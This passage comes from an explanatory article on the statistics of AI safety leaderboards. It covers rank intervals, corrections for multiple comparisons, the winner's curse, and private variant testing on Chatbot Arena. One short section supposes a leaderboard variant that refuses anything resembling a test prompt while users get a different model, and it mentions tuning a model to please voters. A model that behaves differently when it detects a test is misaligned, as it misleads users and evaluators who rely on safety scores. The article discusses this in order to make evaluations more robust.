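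Combining findings also compounds the errors. A reader who sees "A is safer than B" and "B is safer than C" will conclude that A is safer than C. Family-wise control gives a 95% chance that all the findings are true, in which case every conclusion that follows from them is also true. False discovery control provides no such guarantee, because a single false finding can lead to many false conclusions. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, therefore apply Holm's correction before they turn pairwise tests into ranges of possible ranks.

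Findings can contradict one another by forming a cycle, in which A is found safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. This can happen when different pairs are compared on different prompts, but not when every model has a score on every prompt and each finding favors the model with the better average score. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) treats a cycle as proof that at least one finding is wrong and recommends reporting it.

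Even if every finding is correct, some pairs of models may remain unresolved. The data may show that model A differs from model C without showing that model B differs from either. "Not significantly different" therefore doesn't divide models into separate groups, as "equally safe" would.

### If no two models are equally safe

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) reject the premise of all these procedures. They argue that it makes little sense to guard against finding a difference where none exists, because no two groups are ever exactly equal. This is almost certainly true of AI models too. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong (a Type S error) or its size wrong (a Type M error).

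Their alternative is a *multilevel model*, which treats the models' true failure rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the scores. Suppose the ten observed rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and each has a standard error of 1.4. Since variances add, the true rates have a standard deviation of about √(2² − 1.4²), or 1.4 points. About half the observed variance is noise, so the multilevel model moves each score halfway towards the leaderboard's average, and a 2-point gap between two models shrinks to 1 point.

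In general, with σ for the spread of the true rates and s for the standard error, a gap keeps this share of its size:

σ² / (σ² + s²)

The number of standard errors between two models also shrinks, but by less, because it is multiplied by the square root of that share. In the example it falls by about 30%. If the true rates had a spread of only 0.7 points, it would fall by 55%, so the method is stricter when the models are more similar. The ranking stays the same if all the scores are equally precise, but the scores of models tested on fewer prompts move further towards the average, which can change their rank.

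Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on coaching for a college entrance exam at eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests of the 28 pairs of schools produced at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The multilevel model gave at least one significant difference in 5% of runs, and 89% of these differences had the right direction, without a separate correction for multiple comparisons.

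They also compared the mathematics scores of US states, where the real differences are large. The multilevel model supported more claims than a false discovery correction did, partly because its cutoff was looser. They declared a difference when 95% of the simulated values favoured one state, which corresponds to a two-sided level of 0.10.

Corrections can still be justified if no two models are equal, because a significant result can put a pair of models in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues proved that if no two groups are equal, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% keeps the expected share of wrong directions to about 2.5%, under the same conditions as before. An operator who considers tiny differences irrelevant can also test against a margin, as Neuhof and Benjamini do with 2 percentage points.

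Multilevel modelling relies more heavily on its statistical assumptions, as Gelman and colleagues acknowledge. It usually assumes that the true failure rates follow a bell curve, which fits badly if nine AI models are similar and one is dangerous. The dangerous model's estimated rate then moves towards the others, making it look safer. Failure rates near zero also don't follow a bell curve, though working with log-odds helps. A developer might also reasonably object that its published failure rate depends on which competitors are on the leaderboard.

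A mixed model shrinks only the effects that the analyst treats as random. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites Gelman and colleagues as a reason to skip the correction for multiple comparisons, but the random effects it lists are for participants and conclusions, so shrinkage wouldn't pull together the averages of the groups being compared. Mandujano Reyes treats the AI models as fixed effects in a mixed model and is right to still correct for multiple comparisons.

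Even Gelman and colleagues say a correction "may not be such a bad idea" when the true differences are close to zero. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, for which they counted 20 comparisons the researcher could have made. The true differences between the safest models on a leaderboard may well be close to zero too. Shrunken scores probably give better estimates of the gaps between models, but a public claim that one developer's model is worse than another's should also pass a family-wise test.

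### When new models keep arriving

All four procedures require the complete list of p-values, but public boards keep adding models. The HELM board grew from 24 models to 81, which raised the number of pairs from 276 to 3,240.

Redoing the correction at every release can change earlier findings. With Bonferroni, an eleventh model lowers the cutoff from 0.00111 to 0.00091, so a difference with a p-value of 0.001 would no longer be significant, even though neither of those two models had changed. Each release also has its own chance of a false finding, so the 5% limit applies to each table separately, and the chance of at least one false finding across all releases can be higher.

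To keep the family-wise rate below 5% permanently, the operator can divide the 5% among all future models in advance. One way is to give the k-th model a share of 0.05/(k(k − 1)), because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … never exceeds 1, however many models arrive. The k-th model adds k − 1 new pairs, which split its share equally. The cutoff per pair is 0.000045 for the eleventh model and 0.0000003 for the 56th. The operator never has to withdraw earlier findings, but can rarely distinguish later models from the others.

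*Online* false discovery control eases this by raising the cutoff for later tests with each finding. In a simple rule that Javanmard and Montanari proposed in 2015, the operator again fixes a series of shares that add up to 5%, one for each future test. The cutoff for each test is its share multiplied by one more than the number of findings so far, so after 20 findings it is 21 times as large as it would be with none. A larger cutoff makes a false finding more likely, but each false finding is a smaller part of a longer list, and for independent tests the two effects cancel out.

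A new model's comparisons are not independent, since they all involve that model. The rule also makes the outcome depend on the order in which models arrive. A model that joins after a run of findings faces a looser test than one that joined just before the run, which is tolerable for screening but hard to defend as the basis for an accusation. Khosravi and Huo's method lets an operator check the results as often as it likes, but it requires a fixed set of models, so it doesn't solve this problem.

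A remedy that needs fewer tests is to compare each new model with one fixed reference model instead of with every model on the board. Adding the 56th model then requires one test instead of 55, and under the permanent family-wise rule the cutoff for that test is 0.000016, 55 times as large as before. The board could still show which new models are safer than the reference, but it would have no certified order among the new models.

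## Rank intervals and the set of possible winners

An interval for a single score can't establish a model's rank or which model is safest, because both also depend on the other models' scores. Model A's failure rate of 3%, for example, has a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. That interval would be the same whether every other model had failed on 7 of the 200 prompts or on 70, but A's rank would be very uncertain in the first case and nearly certain in the second.

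Statisticians answer both questions using pairwise differences. A difference is *certified* here if it stays significant after a family-wise correction such as Holm's.

### From certified differences to positions

A *rank interval* is the range of positions a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. On a board of M models, where rank 1 is the safest, Khosravi and Huo calculate it by counting:

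best possible rank = 1 + number of models certified safer

worst possible rank = M − number of models certified less safe

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models that are actually safer. If every certified difference is true, all the models certified as safer than it really are safer, so it can't rank better than the first limit. Counting the models certified as less safe gives the second limit in the same way.

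Suppose a board has five models, A to E, tested on the same 200 prompts, with the same results for A and B as before. Six of the ten pairs have exact McNemar p-values below their Holm cutoffs. The last pair to pass is A and C. A alone failed on 2 prompts and C alone on 14, which gives a p-value of 0.004, below the cutoff of 0.01. For the next pair, D and E, D alone failed on 8 prompts and E alone on 22. The p-value of 0.016 is above the cutoff of 0.0125, so Holm's procedure stops there.

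| Model | Failures in 200 | 95% interval for the score | Certified safer | Certified less safe | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.4–6.4% | none | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 10 | 2.7–9.0% | none | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 18 | 5.8–13.8% | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 26 | 9.0–18.4% | A, B | none | 3–5 |
| E | 40 | 15.0–26.1% | A, B, C | none | 4–5 |

The score intervals of A and C overlap, but the paired test rules out third place for A.

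Holm's correction gives at least a 95% chance that all six certified differences are true, in which case all five rank intervals are correct. Neuhof and Benjamini call this guarantee for the whole table *simultaneous coverage*. With *marginal coverage*, each interval has a 95% chance of being correct on its own, which is enough for a reader who chose a model before seeing the results. If that model were D, only its four comparisons would need correcting, the cutoff for D against E would rise to 0.025, and D's interval would narrow to 3–4. A reader who picks D because of its rank in the results needs the wider interval.

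The intervals also show that A and B are among the three safest models and that E is not. C and D could each be in or out of that group.

Dividing the models into tiers is harder. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, work down the leaderboard and keep adding models to a tier as long as all their rank intervals share a position. A, B and C share position 2, so they form the first tier, even though A is certified safer than C. Khosravi and Huo place each model one tier below the lowest-placed model certified safer than it. This gives the tiers A and B, then C and D, then E, although the data don't separate B from C. Because B is indistinguishable from both A and C, any grouping must either put A and C in the same tier or separate B from at least one of them. An operator who publishes tiers should state the rule and print the rank intervals next to the tiers.

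### Which models could be the safest

Many readers only want to know which model is safest, and *multiple comparisons with the best* addresses this narrower question. The analyst drops every model that has a significantly safer rival. The remaining models are the possible winners, and this set contains the truly safest model with at least 95% probability.

Finding the set of possible winners takes a milder correction than ranking every model. The set is wrong only if it leaves out the safest model, so the only comparisons that can cause an error are those between that model and its M − 1 rivals. The analyst doesn't know which model is safest, so the same threshold applies to all of them. With ten equally precise scores, a model drops out when it trails the leader by more than about 2.4 standard errors of the difference, compared with 3.26 for a Bonferroni correction over all 45 pairs. If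 that standard error is 1.4 points, as for A and B, every model within about 3.4 points of the leader stays in the set. On the five-model board, the set is A and B.

A paired bootstrap can find the threshold from the data. In each resample, the analyst measures how far each difference between models moves from its observed value and records the largest movement. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these largest movements.

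*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, applied such a bootstrap to data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks models on ability tests. Depending on the test, the model ranked first was the true best 0% to 58% of the time. The sets of possible winners contained the true best at least 95% of the time on synthetic data and on six calibrated tasks, but they included 8 to 35 models. The top rank was similarly unstable in a simulation of Chatbot Arena.

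Percentages this low are plausible when many models are nearly tied. If 35 models were practically tied, the true best would rank first about 3% of the time. These percentages don't measure how much a reader loses by trusting the reported winner. When the leaders are that close, the loss may be tiny, in which case a wrong first place matters more for the developer's publicity than for the user's safety.

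### Why a simple bootstrap fails near ties

A quicker way to get rank intervals is to resample the prompts many times, rank the models each time and report the middle 95% of each model's positions. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a contest in detecting hallucinations by AI models that process images, reports such intervals from 25,000 resamples, along with the probability that each system outranks the next one down. For neighbouring systems at the top of the English table, this probability ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, so the published order of two neighbours held in fewer than half of the resamples.

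The weakness of this method is that it treats luck in the original scores as real differences in safety. If ten equally safe models have independent, equally precise scores, each has a 10% chance of coming first in a fresh test. But in the original test, the luckiest model probably scored about 1.5 standard errors better than their shared true rate, and the unluckiest about 1.5 worse. Each resample adds new noise to those scores, so the luckiest model comes first in about 44% of resamples and the unluckiest in about 0.1%. The unluckiest model's interval therefore wrongly excludes first place.

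*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that, in simulations with tied models, bootstrap rank intervals were correct only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for intervals built from Holm-corrected tests. This was a strict standard, since a correct interval had to contain every position that the tied models shared. Without ties, the bootstrap intervals were correct 98% of the time. Exact ties are unlikely on a real leaderboard, but a gap much smaller than the standard error causes nearly the same problem.

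Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing fewer tasks in each resample than the test contains, which makes the resampling noise larger relative to the luck already in the test results. For a test with 500 tasks, they draw 268, which makes the noise about 1.37 times as large as drawing 500 would. Their proof requires the resample's share of the test to approach zero as the test grows, but 268 is more than half of 500, so some of the original luck probably still affects the intervals. They know of no general rule with theoretical guarantees for choosing the resample size.

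They applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with results for 173 systems. Two systems tied for first with 79.2%, each with an 80% rank interval of 1 to 6. The two systems tied for ninth each had an interval of 5 to 21. The top tier contained 13 systems when they used 80% intervals, 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals, so readers need to know the confidence level before comparing tiers from two boards. More than one model was in the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined. The top tier included 19 of 81 models on a benchmark with only 50 tasks, and 2 of 63 on one with 988 tasks.

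### Ranks that change with the subject

A rank interval also depends on what the analyst counts as one independent result. Neuhof and Benjamini showed this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They had 570,000 graded answers for each of 15 models, from 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 wordings of the prompt.

Treating every answer as a separate result narrowed each model's rank interval to a single position. When the answers were averaged within each subject and the 57 subjects were treated as the results, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The gaps between the models' scores were the same in both analyses, but the estimated uncertainty was larger in the second because some models were relatively better at some subjects than at others.

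The prompt wordings mattered much less. With the 100 wordings as the results, the order again looked almost settled. A random 57 of the wordings gave a similar result, so having more wordings than subjects doesn't explain this.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro. For four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, the test was too small to reach 80% power at the 0.05 level. Allowing for clustering by subject raised the number to six.

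Subjects also differ in how well they separate models. In virology, the 15 models were almost indistinguishable, while in clinical knowledge they formed several distinct groups. Neuhof and Benjamini excluded 27 subjects in which at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three, and recalculated the intervals. They reserved 30% of the permitted error for choosing the subjects and 70% for the final intervals, because using the same data for both steps would otherwise make the result look too certain.

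Their hierarchical method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* answers a different question, which is where a model would rank on a new task. It has two steps:

1. For each task, such as one MMLU subject, calculate a rank interval for every model from Holm-corrected paired tests.
2. For each model, sort the best possible ranks from all the tasks and, separately, the worst possible ranks. Cut off a fixed share at the outer end of each list, and use the next values as the limits of the final interval.

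With 47 subjects and a quarter cut off at each end, the final interval runs from the 12th-lowest of the subjects' best possible ranks to the 36th-lowest of their worst possible ranks. This is a *prediction interval* for the model's true rank on a new task. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance that the interval misses that rank is at most the sum of the error rates allowed in the two steps. These were 5% and 50% in the MMLU example, so Neuhof and Benjamini guarantee only 45% coverage. When they checked the intervals on ten held-out subjects, coverage was at least 45% for every model.

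| Results treated as independent | What the rank interval covers |
|---|---|
| Every graded answer | The order on these questions, subjects and wordings |
| Prompt wordings | The average order under new wordings, with the same questions |
| Subjects | The average order over new subjects of the same kind |
| Subjects, hierarchical method | One model's position on a single new subject |

The first three kinds of interval narrow as results accumulate, because they concern an average. The hierarchical interval stays about the same width however many tasks the operator adds, because a model's true rank varies from task to task. Two models can have the same interval for different reasons. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, one model's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while another's was clear on some and uncertain on others.

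### Hospitals, schools and neighbourhoods

Statisticians studied these problems before AI leaderboards existed. In the early 1990s, New York State published death rates after heart bypass surgery for named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, took the first 17 of the 87 surgeons and simulated thousands of sets of death rates compatible with the data. They ranked the surgeons in each set and reported the range covering the middle 95% of each surgeon's ranks. The adjusted death rates ran from about 1% to 5.5%, yet only five surgeons could be placed with confidence in the upper or lower half.

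Critics had noticed that 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, and blamed the way the list adjusted for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when people who perform similarly are ranked.

They also fitted a multilevel model, which made the individual death rates more accurate but the ranks even less certain. With this model, they could confidently place only two surgeons in the bottom half. An operator who shrinks failure rates in this way should expect wider rank intervals.

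For schools, they used the exam results of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. In a random sample of 75 institutions, they could not separate about two-thirds of all pairs. They concluded that such rankings can pick out institutions at the extremes for further study but can't support definitive judgments.

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) developed confidence sets for ranks and applied them to places ranked by poor children's chances of rising in income. The sets were small for the 50 most populous US commuting zones but much less informative for all zones together. A 2022 summary under the same title, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, discusses a Seattle-area housing programme that helped families move to neighbourhoods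 ranked in the top third for mobility. Given the uncertainty in the ranks, all but two of the 397 census tracts could have been in the top third.

### What wide intervals still settle

The size of the set of possible winners depends more on the data than on the method. Mogstad and colleagues also ranked countries by their school test scores in PISA, an international survey, and that order held up well. A set of 35 possible winners looks useless to somebody who has to choose one model, and an operator may fear that readers will ignore a leaderboard without a named winner, but printing a single position for each census tract wouldn't have made the Seattle ranking more informative.

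Even wide intervals usually rule out many models, because most pairs on a large board are far apart. Khosravi and Huo analysed results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. After half of the MMLU questions, they could certify 86% of the true differences among all the models, but only 50% of those among the top twenty. These figures support only the narrow claim about the models' order on the full set of questions. Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most were far below it.

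A reader can then choose among the remaining models on price, speed or performance on the harms that matter most to them. Multiple comparisons with the best also gives an upper bound on how much less safe the chosen model could be than the safest one. On the five-model board, B's failure rate is at most about 5 points higher than the safest model's, at 95% confidence. A reader who finds a 5-point difference unacceptable needs a larger test. If A and B are otherwise equal, A is still the better choice, because its lower observed failure rate makes it the best guess for the safer model, even without a significant difference.

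A more serious drawback is that imprecise tests help weak models. A test with 50 prompts leaves more models in the set of possible winners than one with 5,000, and the developer of any of them could advertise a "statistical tie for first place". Belonging to the set isn't evidence that a model is safe, or even that it is as safe as the leader. An operator can make it harder to advertise such ties by printing the failure rate and number of prompts beside every rank interval.

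### Applying this to safety tests

The AI experiments in this section all used tests of ability, such as coding and exam questions. The formulas for rank intervals apply equally to safety tests because they need only a list of certified differences. With safety tests, the bootstrap still fails near ties, and analysts still have to decide what counts as an independent result. The sizes of the sets and tiers do not carry over, partly because current safety boards often have only 15 to 30 models, too few for a set of 35. Very unsafe models are also easy to rule out, but the safest models fail so rarely that the results for two of them may differ on only a handful of prompts. McNemar's test is then a better basis for the intervals than the paired t-tests that Neuhof and Benjamini used.

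Grading errors also affect rank intervals. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly flagged more of A's safe answers than B's. With 10,000 prompts, B's apparent lead in safety would usually be statistically significant. A's best possible rank would then be 2, even though A is the safer model.

The closest equivalent to an exam subject is a type of harm, such as fraud or cyberattacks, and most safety boards cover only a few. If model A did better than model B on all five of a board's harm types, a test that counted only which model did better on each type would give a p-value of 0.06, however many prompts each type contained. The hierarchical method is also limited by the number of benchmarks. With five benchmarks, as on the first HELM Safety board, and 95% rank intervals on each, it can guarantee at most about 62% coverage for a sixth benchmark, and a 90% guarantee would require at least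 39 benchmarks.

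## Errors from picking winners and updating a live leaderboard

The model in first place usually got there partly by luck, so its true failure rate is probably higher than published. A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it assumes someone chose the model before seeing the scores. Live leaderboards add two related problems. People check the results repeatedly as they come in, and developers may test several versions of a model but publish only the best score.

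### The winner's curse

Suppose that all ten models on the invented board have a true failure rate of 5%, and that the operator tests each on its own random set of 200 prompts. A model then fails on 10 prompts on average, give or take about 3, so the luckiest of the ten will probably fail on far fewer. To find out how many, let X be one model's number of failures. The lowest of the ten counts is at least k only if all ten counts are, which has probability P(X ≥ k)¹⁰. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected lowest count:

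P(X ≥ 1)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 2)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 3)¹⁰ + … ≈ 5.6

The best score therefore averages 2.8%, even though every model truly fails 5% of the time. This is the *winner's curse*, in which the top score tends to overstate a model's true performance because the model came first partly by luck. On 73% of such boards, at least one model would score 3% or lower, as Model A did. The top model's 95% Wilson interval would lie entirely below the true rate about 9% of the time, compared with 1% for a model chosen in advance.

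A good approximation for any number of equally safe models is:

expected best score ≈ p − c × SE

Here c is the expected maximum of a set of random draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each model. It is 0.56 for 2 models, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. For the ten models above, the formula gives 2.6%, which is slightly too low because small failure counts have a skewed distribution. If all the models get the same prompts and every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, as for A and B, it would be 1.7 points instead of 2.4.

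The model in last place has usually been unlucky, so it looks less safe than it is. Real differences between models reduce this effect and the opposite one for the model in first place, since a model that is far safer than the rest will come first with or without luck.

For very safe models, the bias is smaller in percentage points but can be more misleading. If ten models each fail 1% of the time, there is a 76% chance that at least one completes its 200 prompts without a failure. For a model chosen in advance that has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. If the model was picked out of the ten because of its clean record, the limit has to rise to about 2.6%.

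### Correcting the top score

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by repeating the selection on resampled data. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test with 500 tasks and 173 systems, the correction works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks from the 500, as in the paired bootstrap.
2. Rank the systems on these tasks. Take the winner's score on them and subtract the same system's score on all 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
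4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck plays a larger part in a smaller test.

The score on all 500 tasks stands in for the true success rate, so the difference in step 2 measures how much luck contributed to the winner's score in that resample. Repeating the calculation for second place, third place and so on gives a correction for every position.

Luck in the original scores makes the estimated bias too small. As with rank intervals, drawing fewer tasks than the test contains reduces this effect. If the systems are exactly tied and their results are independent, the method recovers about √(N/(N + m)) of the bias on average, where N is the number of tasks in the test and m is the number drawn. For a 500-task test, that is 71% when m is 500 and 81% when m is 268. Xu and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with two nearly tied systems, where the correction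 reduced the bias by 82%, from 1.23 points to 0.22.

Drawing only 41 tasks would recover 96%, but resamples that small hide real differences. In another simulation, two systems had true success rates of 50% and 60%, so the better one nearly always won and the bias was less than 0.01 points. The correction still subtracted 0.18 points on average with 268 tasks and 0.82 points with 41.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The two largest were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. A ranking can be unsettled even when the correction is small, as on SWE-bench Verified, where 13 of the 173 systems are in the top tier.

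To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then rescored the winner on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4. The correction can overshoot. On a 50-task customer-service test, it changed the winning score from 4.35 points too high to 1.59 points too low.

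They also ran a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew the true success rates. The correction reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the typical size of the error (the root mean square) only from 1.97 to 1.55. Because much of the error remains, a corrected score still needs an interval.

The proof assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one population. It also assumes that the models fall into groups whose members perform exactly equally, with clear gaps between groups, which Xu and colleagues describe as an idealization. All 14 benchmarks measure capabilities, such as coding, customer service and following instructions. The method could be applied to safety scores in the same way, but the simulations used to choose the number of tasks had average success rates of 50% and 75%, so they show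 little about models that fail on 1% of prompts. Clustering among tasks can also affect the correction, though resampling whole software projects barely changed it on SWE-bench Verified.

A larger test reduces the bias, but halving the bias takes about four times as many prompts. For ten equally safe models with a 5% failure rate and independent results, reducing the bias to half a percentage point would take about 4,500 prompts per model. Retesting only the winner on fresh prompts requires less testing. The new score is unbiased because the new sample wasn't used to choose the model.

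### Checking results as they arrive

Operators of live boards rarely wait for a planned number of results. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the company added models to at least one of its boards on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. Arena also changed how it calculates two of its agent scores, on 30 September and 12 October, and many models moved after the second change. An operator who revises a method after seeing the ranking has one more way to arrive at a chance result, so it helps that Arena publishes its reasons for such changes.

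A test at the 0.05 level limits false alarms to 5% only if the analyst runs it once. The measured gap between two equally safe models drifts up and down as results come in, and each new test gives it another chance to cross the threshold. If the analyst stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the testing can continue indefinitely.

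Khosravi and Huo simulated a leaderboard with six equally good models, 2,000 questions and 200 looks at the results. They used standard rank intervals, built from Holm-corrected tests with a nominal 5% error rate. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with a paired test based on the normal distribution. With a single planned look, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

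Error rates are highest when models are exactly tied. When the models differed by 0.4 points, the error rates over 200 looks were 4.6% with McNemar's test and 11.7% with the other test. Repeated looks are therefore most likely to produce errors at the top of a leaderboard, where several very safe models may be almost tied.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Khosravi and Huo's alternative is a measure of evidence that remains valid however often anyone checks the results. As an illustration, suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, on every prompt, bets a quarter of their current wealth that model A is safer than model B. Their wealth grows by 25% if only B fails and shrinks by 25% if only A fails. It doesn't change if both models fail or both are safe.

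If A isn't really safer, these bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1 unit. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that the probability of *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. The analyst can therefore check after every prompt and declare A safer as soon as the gambler has 20 units.

The best stake depends on the true gap, which nobody knows, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. In the 200-prompt test, B alone failed on 6 prompts and A alone on 2. The five gamblers would average about 1.8 units at the end, far below the 20 they need.

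To rank a whole board, the method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including orderings with ties. If an ordering is correct, the gamblers who bet against it should not win much. Once their average wealth reaches 20, the method permanently drops that ordering. The operator publishes only conclusions shared by all remaining orderings. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, this produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so larger boards may need a shortcut, which might certify fewer differences.

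The method's drawback is lower power, especially early in a test. To certify a difference between two models, it needs 13 consecutive disagreements favouring the same model, while a single exact McNemar test needs 6. Khosravi and Huo used real results from ability tests to compare their method with the strongest fixed-sample method at one planned look, halfway through each test. Their method certified at least as many differences on five of six benchmarks and trailed by four percentage points on the other. But on one of the six, ARC-Challenge, their method couldn't certify any of the true differences among the top twenty models at the halfway point.

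These results concern the order of the models on a fixed list of questions. The method gains power as the list runs out because fewer questions remain that could reverse a lead. This gain doesn't apply to claims about all similar prompts, so the loss of power would probably be larger for them. The method also requires that nobody chooses the next prompt based on earlier results, so it can't be used for contests like Hazard Hunt, where attackers repeat whatever has just worked.

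### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Neither correction works if some results are missing from the table. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, whose scores come from users' votes. They analysed data on 2 million head-to-head comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 27 anonymous Meta models were on the main board in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 16 more were on the board for models that process images. A developer could look at each variant's score, publish the one it preferred and withdraw the rest. The abstract of the paper's later conference version reports that one developer tested 27 private variants before a public model appeared in second place. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the board.

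To measure the effect of luck, researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the leaderboard's operators. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, since renamed Arena, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped. It estimated the gain from choosing the luckiest variant at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes come in. It also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for.

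The two sides disagreed most over a simulation in the paper. The paper's text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary in it reports about 100 points from testing 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the company's side, objects that the simulation mixes two effects. A developer who tests many variants may choose one that is truly better, which benchmarks are partly meant to help developers do, or one that scored higher by luck, and only the second choice is a statistical error.

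That distinction is right, and the winner's curse formula largely reconciles the remaining figures. The margins for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score. The 17-point gap is therefore about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, so LMArena was correct that the scores are compatible. But a gap that could easily arise by chance was enough to move one copy past four models. With the same standard error, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 25 points by chance. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which requires roughly five times as many votes.

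Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models had only 47. This can distort a ranking because the prompts change over time. The share of non-English prompts rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. On a safety board, a model retired before attackers found a new trick could look safer than one tested against it.

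Arena has since changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons that appear often, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the public release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, promises a public list of retired models and says that nobody can pause or stop a public model's test once it has begun.

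The policy still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models.

### The same incentive on a safety board

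Suppose ten developers have equally safe models with a true failure rate of 5%. Nine submit one model each. The tenth tests K equally safe variants, each on its own 200 prompts, and publishes only the best result. Each of the K + 9 results has the same chance of being the best, so the tenth developer's chance of first place is K/(K + 9). Each rival beats all K variants with probability 1/(K + 1), so the tenth developer's average rank is 1 + 9/(K + 1).

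| Variants tested | Average published failure rate | Chance of first place | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 36% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 53% | 1.8 |
| 27 | 2.2% | 75% | 1.3 |

A less safe model can overtake a safer one in the same way. If one model fails 6% of the time and another 5%, and each developer submits a single result, the less safe model ranks higher about 33% of the time. If its developer publishes only the best of ten results, that rises to 79%. The correction by Xu and colleagues wouldn't account for this, because it resamples only the models in the table, which omits the other nine results.

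The gain is smaller if every variant gets the same fixed list of prompts, because the scores of identical variants then differ only through randomness in their answers. With the split of variance assumed earlier for Model B, the gain would shrink by about a quarter. Arena's main defence is that new votes gradually reduce the effect of luck, but a board that runs a fixed list once collects no new results. The gain would therefore remain unless the operator retested the published model on new prompts.

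Developers would also have reason to choose variants that do well on the test without being safer in use. In April 2025, Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to please voters. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and that they were adding the publicly released version to the board (quoted in Willison, 2025). On a safety board, a developer could similarly enter a variant that refuses anything resembling a test prompt, while giving users a different model. Arena now requires developers who release a model early on its site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly.

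Private tests can also reveal a leaderboard's prompts to developers. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of Chatbot Arena's prompts when they tested one variant and 19.4% when they tested three. On a safety leaderboard, a developer could train its next model on the attack prompts it received.

A leaderboard operator that keeps its prompts secret can prevent much of this by limiting private tests and publishing how many variants each developer tried. If the prompts are public, as with AdvBench, a developer can run the whole test in-house as often as it likes and release only the variant that scored best. No leaderboard rule can prevent that, but a retest on unpublished prompts would remove the advantage gained by luck.

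## Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko ratings for AI models

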